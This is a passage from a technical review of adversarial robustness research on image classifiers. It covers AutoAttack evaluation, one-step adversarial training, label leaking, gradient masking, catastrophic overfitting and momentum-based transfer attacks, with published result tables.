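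The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein averaged the remaining accuracy over 43 models with L∞ defences. With cross-entropy, the best version of PGD left 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss reduced the average to 48.53%. The difference was much larger for one CIFAR-10 model, where APGD left an accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with targeted DLR.

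These results give mixed support to Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. AutoAttack reduced the reported accuracy of their own CIFAR-10 network only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of their MNIST network only from 89.62% to 88.50%. On MNIST the strongest component was Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so falls outside the conjecture. But other defences often appeared to resist PGD only because PGD had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

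### White-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses it, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark. It takes so much computation that some researchers run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used 40 steps instead of 100, which makes its results less comparable with the RobustBench ranking.

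Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack tests each model at only one budget, since a model that leads at that budget may fall behind at another. When they changed the L2 budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences they studied moved at least five places in the ranking.

They instead combined several attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, including a version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs, and measured robustness over a range of budgets. They compared each method with the best result that any attack in their collection found for each image. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞. Under L∞, the gains were less than one percentage point on their scale for every test model. These results are a good reason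 to report robustness across budgets, but not to distrust AutoAttack's L∞ results.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the AttackBench tests of 102 attacks on nine networks and reaches similar conclusions about individual attacks. The most consistent were APGD, DDN, σ-zero and PDPGD, which handles the size of the perturbation and the misclassification as separate parts of one optimisation problem.

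Researchers are also still improving the loss. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a higher cross-entropy loss doesn't always bring an image closer to misclassification. For example, they compared PGD with another attack on the same CIFAR-10 image. PGD's version had a loss of 1.196, but the true class still led with a probability of 30%, ahead of 20% for the runner-up. The other attack's version had a lower loss, 1.057, but the network gave a wrong class 57% and the true one 35%. PGD had spread the lost probability over many classes, so none overtook the true class.

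Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), first lowers the true class's probability and then concentrates the rest on one other class. It still uses sign steps with clipping. On four defended CIFAR-10 networks, the average success rates were 49.3% for PGD, 50.1% for APGD, 52.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack under the same budget, and 54.3% for SDM. The APGD figure is for a single attack, and Liu and colleagues describe SDM as only comparable to the full AutoAttack. They also say that SDM was the strongest single attack at every budget, but APGD was slightly ahead in their CIFAR-10 results from ε = 16 upwards.

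FGSM now serves mostly as a baseline that needs little compute. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, still runs it for L∞ alongside PGD and APGD. Croce and Hein class it as a weaker version of PGD, and Mądry and colleagues warned in 2017 against evaluating a defence with FGSM alone. They cited a defence by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban with a reported accuracy of 70% under FGSM at ε = 0.7, a budget large enough to turn every image plain grey.

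## Experiments that train models on one-step examples

FGSM needs so little computation that researchers can run it on every batch of images during training. They began doing this to make networks more robust, but the experiments also showed that a network can learn to make one-step attacks fail while remaining almost as easy to fool in other ways.

### Mixing clean and altered digits

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Szegedy and colleagues' early trial relied on L-BFGS, which was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM instead and minimised the average of two losses:

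½·loss(θ, x, y) + ½·loss(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

Here g is again the input gradient. They recomputed the altered images throughout training, so the examples always targeted the current weights.

Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 lowered a maxout network's error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network was then enlarged from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four of five runs ended with a clean error of 0.77% and one with 0.83%. The error on adversarially altered validation digits determined when to stop training. The mean clean error of the five runs, 0.782%, was the best published result for models that ignore the layout of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

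The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size didn't help. Moving each pixel up or down by ε at random left the error at 86.2%, and drawing each change uniformly from the permitted range left it at 90.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training with perturbations proportional to the raw gradient. The sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so training on FGSM examples treats each perturbation as fixed. With a raw-gradient step, training can account for how the perturbation changes with the weights. Even so, it reduced the error on clean digits much less than FGSM training did, perhaps because the raw-gradient examples were easier.

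The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 17.9% on examples made with its own gradients and 19.6% on examples made on the original network. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, but here the examples made without access did slightly better. This result looks more important now than it did in 2014.

### Scaling up to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each processing 32 images at a time. Their procedure was:

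1. Replace 16 of the 32 images with one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, made with the current weights.
2. Compute the loss on all 32, giving each altered image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one.
3. Update the weights and take a new batch.

Each training image was given a new random ε between 0 and 16, with small values more likely. Training with a fixed ε made the network robust only to that value. The first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates used only clean images.

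The table gives top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Clean accuracy differs slightly between rows because the iterative tests came from a separate evaluation.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
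| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| I-FGSM | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| I-FGSM | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, the defence raised accuracy against the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. But accuracy was still only 1.5% against the iterative least-likely-class attack, and the defended network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against I-FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and gave no benefit. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

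### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which shows that the attack was not working as intended. At ε = 16, its accuracy was 87.0% on FGSM images and 76.6% on clean images.

They attributed this to FGSM's use of the true label to compute the perturbation. The perturbation is a simple and predictable function of that label, so the network can learn to read the label from it, an effect they called label leaking. They counted an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classified an example made with the true label but misclassified one made without it. The MNIST network from 2014 also leaked labels, but only 79 of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few for anyone to notice at the time.

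Making the examples without the true label fixes this. When both training and testing used steps towards the least likely class, accuracy at ε = 16 was 72.0%, below the 77.3% on clean examples, as expected. Kurakin and colleagues also recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

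They compared several one-step methods for training after 90,000 updates:

| Training examples | Attack in the test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted class | FGSM | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| One step, random class | FGSM | 76.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| One step, least likely class | FGSM | 76.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
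| Raw gradient, L2 scaling | One step, least likely class | 76.8% | 44.0% | 22.5% |
| Raw gradient, L∞ scaling | One step, least likely class | 75.6% | 52.2% | 25.0% |
| Random signs | FGSM | 76.5% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

Training on steps towards a random or least likely class worked best. Training on FGSM examples gave higher scores, but label leaking inflates them. Training on steps away from the predicted class barely helped, which is surprising because that attack is identical to FGSM whenever the network's prediction is right.

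The two rows for raw-gradient training come from a different test attack, so their accuracies, which are the lowest at ε = 16, aren't comparable with the rest. A better comparison is with the ordinary network from the previous table, which trained for longer and had accuracies of 30.8% at ε = 2 and 29.5% at ε = 16 under the same attack as the raw-gradient rows. By that comparison, raw-gradient training helped against small sign perturbations but not against large ones.

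The scaling may explain part of this. The published L2 formula gives the whole perturbation a length of ε. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, so at ε = 16 a typical value would change by only 0.03 levels out of 255. If the code followed the formula, the network trained on nearly clean images.

### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why these models fail against iterative attacks. A network can reach a low loss on one-step examples by classifying every image within the budget correctly, or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the gradient points in a useless direction and the attack produces harmless examples. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

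Tramèr and colleagues looked for gradient masking in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, a single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss surface had not simply become flat. The network had trained on steps towards the least likely class, which avoids label leaking but did not prevent masking.

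If masking is the problem, attacks that use another network's gradients should work better. At ε = 16, the defended network had an error rate of 26.6% on one-step examples made with its own gradients, and between 35.2% and 36.3% on examples made with those of four other networks. The defended network's gradients were also less useful for attacking other networks. Its examples produced a 31.1% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3.

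Tramèr and colleagues designed a one-step attack, R+FGSM, to get around the bent region:

1. Move every pixel up or down by α at random, with α smaller than ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at this new image.
3. Move every pixel by the remaining ε − α along the sign of its gradient entry.

The attack sets α to half of ε. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 100 moves to 92 or 108 at random, and the gradient step then takes it to 84, 100 or 116. The attack still computes only one gradient. The table gives top-1 error rates on ImageNet for versions aimed at the least likely class.

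| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Using half the perturbation budget for a random first step more than doubled the error rate on the defended Inception v3. This attack also caused more errors than one that computed a gradient for both halves, so the gradient at the clean image was a worse first step for this network than a random direction.

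Training on R+FGSM examples did not make models robust to multi-step attacks. On MNIST, a network trained this way had over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Ensemble adversarial training

A network can mask its gradients only because the attack used in its training depends on its own weights. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the examples from other, already trained networks. Each batch draws its one-step examples from either the network being trained or one of these fixed networks, and the altered images replace half the batch. The network's weights don't affect the fixed networks' examples, so changing the shape of its loss surface doesn't weaken them.

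They tested the result by transferring FGSM, R+FGSM, PGD and other attacks from three networks not used in the training. The last column gives the highest error rate any of these attacks caused.

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
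| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method made transfer attacks much less effective, with a small loss of clean accuracy. Adding a third fixed network gained almost nothing, which suggests that separating the attack from the network being trained mattered more than the variety of fixed networks. The ratio of one-step to iterative loss rose from 7% to between 13% and 18% on the Inception v3 networks, so masking decreased. But white-box iterative attacks still worked about as well as before, so the method is a defence against attackers who don't have the weights. Later researchers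 used networks trained this way as targets for momentum attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training does give robustness to multi-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues had shown, but it computes several gradients for every image. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM and changed where it starts:

1. Change each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
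2. Compute the input gradient there.
3. Take a sign step of size 1.25ε.
4. Clip the total change to the budget and update the weights on the result.

R+FGSM also begins with a random step, but that step has a fixed size, while the new version can start anywhere within the budget. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, ten runs of R+FGSM training averaged 35% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The new version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

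Their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8 show how sensitive the method is. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
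| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start was as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but PGD training with the same modern learning-rate schedule was more than four points better. An exact verification method, which doesn't depend on any attack, showed that the robustness was real, at least on small networks. At ε = 0.1, it confirmed 96.8% accuracy for an FGSM-trained MNIST network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one.

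The two results of 0.0% are examples of catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for many epochs (passes through the training images), and then accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero while accuracy under FGSM rises. A short PGD test on one batch after each epoch is enough to detect this, so the trainer can stop and keep an earlier network, but that network is usually less accurate on clean images.

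### Why the loss stops being locally linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 through the collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average of

cos(∇ₓ loss(x, y), ∇ₓ loss(x + η, y))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear over the permitted region, as FGSM assumes. Within that one epoch it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image carried almost no information about the gradient nearby.

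The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. A tiny change to the image then switched many rectified linear units on or off, and each switch changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers couldn't find specific filters that caused the problem.

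Wong and colleagues had thought a random start worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training networks on PGD examples in which every pixel was changed by exactly ε, up or down. These networks reached 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so that kind of variety isn't necessary.

They argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. With d pixel values and a step of size α, the root-mean-square length after clipping is

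√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For α = 1.25ε this is 0.89ε√d, or about 7 levels per pixel when ε = 8. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If that explains why the random start helps, FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start should do about as well. With early stopping, accuracy was 45.4% for this shorter step, 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step of 8.

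A random start therefore only raises the ε at which training fails. On CIFAR-10 it worked up to ε = 9, but robust accuracy fell to zero at ε = 10. The same paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the alignment to the training loss. It prevented this failure even at ε = 32, but it has to differentiate a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM.

N-FGSM (de Jorge et al., 2022) avoids that extra training time. It draws the random start from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), it took about as long as training with an ordinary random start and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.1% to 47.8%. Its perturbations are probably longer than FGSM's, so shorter perturbations can't fully explain why random starts help.

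### Recent explanations and remedies

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse, although most recent accounts describe a loss surface that bends around the training images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, as an early symptom, a few of the examples meant to raise the loss lower it instead. AAER, a penalty aimed at these examples, can prevent the collapse.

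In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM at many budgets. Accuracy dropped sharply at ε = 2 but was high at ε = 6. The network had learned to resist steps of about the length used in training but had become vulnerable to shorter ones. They call this epsilon overfitting. It fits Kurakin and colleagues' observation ten years earlier that training with a fixed ε gave robustness only at that value.

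Their remedy is to adjust the step size as the loss surface changes. Let g be the gradient that FGSM uses, and g′ the gradient at the altered image, which is available at almost no extra cost from the weight update. They compute

v = sign(g)ᵀg′/‖g‖₁

and average it over recent batches. If the gradient hasn't changed, v is 1. The maximum step for the next batch is 0.02/(1 − v) on the 0–1 scale, capped at 2ε, and each pixel takes a random step between zero and that maximum. With ε = 8, v = 0.9 gives the cap of 16 levels, while v = 0.5 gives about 10. The method therefore takes smaller steps when the surface bends.

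Teymourian and colleagues' own test suggests that the step size matters more than variety in the perturbations, which they call crucial. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, accuracy under PGD was 45.6% for the full method, 45.4% without the random sampling of steps, and 17.2% without the adaptive maximum.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger planted in its training images. This resembles the original explanation of label leaking, with the perturbation as the trigger.

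Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the weights rather than the images. Pan saved a network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. In a run saved every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept its accuracy under PGD between 44% and 46% throughout.

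Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by about three quarters. On this account, the weights drift because losing robustness barely changes the training loss, so training never moves them back.

This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where accuracy on FGSM images doubled, because that should lower the training loss considerably. Pan's networks used strong label smoothing, which may hide some of the change. With that much smoothing, the loss on CIFAR-10 can't go much below 1.4, and uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.3, so a 7.5% change is a larger share of the possible range than it sounds.

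The remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. The timing matters a lot. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by an epoch and led to 7.9%. The reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan combined it with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan notes that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

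### One-step against multi-step training

Pan and Yao trained models with more than twenty fast methods, using the same networks, data and schedule, at ε = 8. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for some of these methods and for Pan's later method. LIET, a 2025 method, removes label information during training. NuAT also penalises differences between a model's outputs for clean and altered images.

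| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |
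| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

The benchmark keeps the network from each run that does best on validation images, usually one from before the collapse, so plain FGSM scores above zero. The fast methods all use averaged weights, so the last row is the fair comparison. The best one-step methods roughly match it in about half the time or less. The resets never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so Pan's small lead there comes from the training loss. Pan is also first author of the benchmark and of LIET, so an independent replication would make these rankings more convincing.

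One-step training is less reliable on unfamiliar datasets. Teymourian and colleagues trained models on PathMNIST using each method's best published settings. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 1.9% for both N-FGSM and AAER and 35.5% for their adaptive method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracies were much closer, at 15.5%, 17.2% and 18.6% respectively. They searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without greatly reducing accuracy on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

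## Experiments on transfer between models and the momentum method

Gradient masking does not protect a network from adversarial examples built on a different network, so it matters which attacks transfer best. Early results suggested that the attacks that fooled the source network most reliably transferred worst. When Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two copies of Inception v3 at ε = 16, I-FGSM's prefiltered transfer rate was ten percentage points below FGSM's, and the iterative least-likely-class method had the lowest rate of all. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source's parameters, but they did not test this.

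### How large the gap is

FGSM's lead over I-FGSM nearly disappears in the unfiltered error rates, because FGSM fools the source less often. The source's error rate was 65% under FGSM and 78% under I-FGSM. It had already misclassified about 22% of the clean images. If it still misclassified those images after the attacks, FGSM fooled it on about 43 of every 100 images and I-FGSM on about 56. Multiplying by the prefiltered rates of 56% and 46% shows that FGSM fooled both networks on about 24 of every 100 images and I-FGSM on about 26.

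FGSM's ten-point lead therefore doesn't mean it fools the target on more photographs. An attacker who can send only a few images would do better with FGSM, because each example that passes the check on the source is more likely to fool the target. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible from a fixed set of photographs would do about equally well with either. The least-likely-class method is poor by both measures, since it fooled both networks on only about 10 images in 100.

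The 56% and 46% also come from the pair of networks with the smallest gap. Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between four networks: the two copies, a version of Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. The averages over all twelve combinations are:

| Measure | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterative least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefiltered, top-1 | 54% | 39% | 12% |
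| Unfiltered, top-1 | 51% | 46% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, top-5 | 26% | 17% | 11% |

Removing the filter cuts FGSM's average lead from 15 points to about 5. Under the top-5 rule, the lead is 9 points even without the filter, and ordinary mistakes matter less because the networks' clean top-5 error is only about 6%. One-step attacks did transfer better in these tests, but by less than in the prefiltered figures.

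Increasing the perturbation size ε also improved transfer. When ε rose from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target model grew by more than 20%.

### The momentum method

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set out to combine the transfer of FGSM with the white-box strength of I-FGSM. In their view, FGSM underfits the source because it relies on a single linear approximation, and I-FGSM overfits because it greedily follows the current gradient at every step. Their remedy comes from network training, where momentum means moving along an accumulated sum of past gradients instead of the latest one. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) works as follows:

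1. Choose the number of steps T and set the step size α to ε/T. Start from the clean image with a running sum g of zero.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Divide it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
4. Multiply the running sum by a decay factor μ and add the normalised gradient.
5. Move every pixel by α according to the sign of its entry in the running sum.
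6. Go back to step 2 until the attack has taken T steps.

As formulas, with x₀ as the clean image and g₀ = 0:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)/‖∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

Since T steps of ε/T add up to ε, no pixel can leave the budget and the attack doesn't need to clip the perturbation.

I-FGSM doesn't need the normalisation, because the sign of a gradient doesn't depend on its length. The momentum method adds gradients together, so their lengths matter, and Dong and colleagues noticed that these vary a lot between steps. Suppose the first gradient is (0.002, 0.001) and the second is (−1, 2). Their plain sum is (−0.998, 2.001), so the first gradient has almost no influence. After normalisation, the gradients are (0.67, 0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67), and their sum is (0.33, 1). The first pixel now moves up instead of down. According to the paper, any other norm would also work.

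The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients influence each step. A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the running sum. With μ = 0, only the current gradient counts, and the attack is I-FGSM. With μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago counts an eighth as much as the current one. With μ = 1, all the normalised gradients so far count equally.

For an L2 budget, the momentum iterative fast gradient method (MI-FGM) keeps the same running sum but follows its direction instead of its sign:

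xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·gₜ₊₁/‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

Both methods also have targeted forms, which step down the loss for a chosen class.

A two-pixel example shows where the attacks differ. Let T = 3, α = 1 and μ = 1, and let the gradients at the three steps be (2, 2), (3, −1) and (1, 1).

| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM perturbation | Normalised gradient | Running sum | MI-FGSM perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
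| 2 | (3, −1) | (2, 0) | (0.75, −0.25) | (1.25, 0.25) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.75, 0.75) | (3, 3) |

At the second step, the gradient for the second pixel reverses, but only weakly. I-FGSM still moves that pixel back by a full step. In MI-FGSM, the earlier gradient outweighs the reversal and the pixel keeps moving up. I-FGSM ends at (3, 1) and MI-FGSM at (3, 3). In a real attack, the two images would differ after the second step, so their third gradients would differ too.

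MI-FGSM's final perturbation also has a larger L2 norm than the other attack's, 4.2 against 3.2, even though both attacks had the same L∞ budget. This difference is central to the dispute over why momentum works.

### Transfer from a single network

Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, so the attacks caused every error. The unfiltered figures above, by contrast, mix ordinary mistakes with transfer. Four of the networks, Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152, had ordinary training. The other three had ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made on other networks. The budget was ε = 16, and the iterative attacks took 10 steps of 1.6 levels with μ = 1.

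The table gives success rates for examples made on Inception v3.

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three networks | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with four networks | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
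| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's average transfer success between ordinary networks without weakening the white-box attack. Across all twelve combinations of ordinary source and target, success rates averaged 29% for FGSM, 24% for I-FGSM and 52% for MI-FGSM. Despite its lower average, I-FGSM beat FGSM when the target was Inception v3 and the source was Inception v4 or Inception ResNet v2.

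Other researchers have reproduced the pattern. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, used the same budget and number of steps on a different set of 1,000 images. For transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, they measured success rates of 38.0% for FGSM, 29.6% for I-FGSM and 54.1% for MI-FGSM. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, halved the budget to ε = 8 and made the examples on ResNet-34. Momentum raised the success rate from 20.6% to 36.8% on Inception v3, and from 13.5% to 26.0% on Swin-T, a vision transformer with a very different architecture from ResNet-34.

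Momentum also helped under an L2 budget. Dong and colleagues capped the perturbation's L2 norm at that of a perturbation changing every input value by 16 levels, though individual pixels could change by more. Success rates over the same twelve combinations averaged 42% for FGM, 42% for its iterative form and 68% for MI-FGM. The one-step attack therefore lost its advantage over the iterative one when both followed the gradient itself instead of its sign.

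An L2 budget does not make the perturbations equally long, so this result does not rule out that momentum helps by making them larger. Each of the ten steps has length ε/10, and the perturbation reaches length ε only if they all point the same way. Ten mutually perpendicular steps would produce a perturbation of length 0.32ε. MI-FGM's steps point in more similar directions than those of the attack without momentum, so its perturbations are probably longer.

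### Attacking several networks at once

An example that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining K source networks, with weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1:

- averaging the logits, then computing one softmax and one loss;
- averaging the predicted probabilities, then computing one loss;
- computing each network's loss separately and averaging the losses.

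They held out one of the four ordinary networks as the target and attacked the other three with equal weights. These are the success rates on Inception v3 when it was the target:

| What the attacker averages | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Probabilities | 42.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% |
| Losses | 42.2% | 63.1% | 81.9% |

Combining the models' logits worked best for every attack and every held-out network. With this method, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 81.2% of the images, Inception ResNet v2 on 76.5% and ResNet-152 on 69.6%.

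The paper's explanation is that logits preserve more detail about how the networks' predictions relate to one another. A simple calculation suggests a more specific reason. Suppose two networks each choose between two classes, and the true class's logit is 10 higher than the other's in the first network but 2 lower in the second. If the attacker averages the losses, a small change to the second network's logits affects the average about 19,000 times as much as the same change to the first network's, so the attack concentrates almost entirely on a network it has already fooled. Averaging the probabilities has the same problem, with a ratio of about 2,300. If the attacker averages the logits, a change to either network's logits counts equally.

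The ensemble results are also some of the best evidence for the overfitting conjecture. With one source, I-FGSM usually transferred worse than FGSM. With three sources and averaged logits, it transferred much better than FGSM, with a success rate of 72.1% against 45.7% on Inception v3. I-FGSM can closely fit the quirks of a single network, but it is harder to exploit the quirks of three networks with one perturbation. Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's average success rate with one source, but raised it by only about a third with three, from 58% to 79%.

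The three networks with ensemble adversarial training were harder to fool. To attack each one, Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on the other six networks, using averaged logits and 20 steps. MI-FGSM succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the images, roughly double the rates for I-FGSM. Under the L2 budget, MI-FGM succeeded on 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4%. The defence was clearly weaker than its earlier transfer tests had suggested, although the attacker had an advantage because the six source networks always included two trained the same way as the target.

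### The original explanations

Dong and colleagues offered three explanations for their results. Momentum might carry the attack past poor local maxima, where the source model's loss is high because of some peculiarity that other networks lack. It might also keep the direction of the steps steadier. They briefly mentioned a third, that steadier steps make the L2 norm of the perturbation larger, which might help by itself. The first two became the usual explanation, and Wiyatno and colleagues repeat them in their review.

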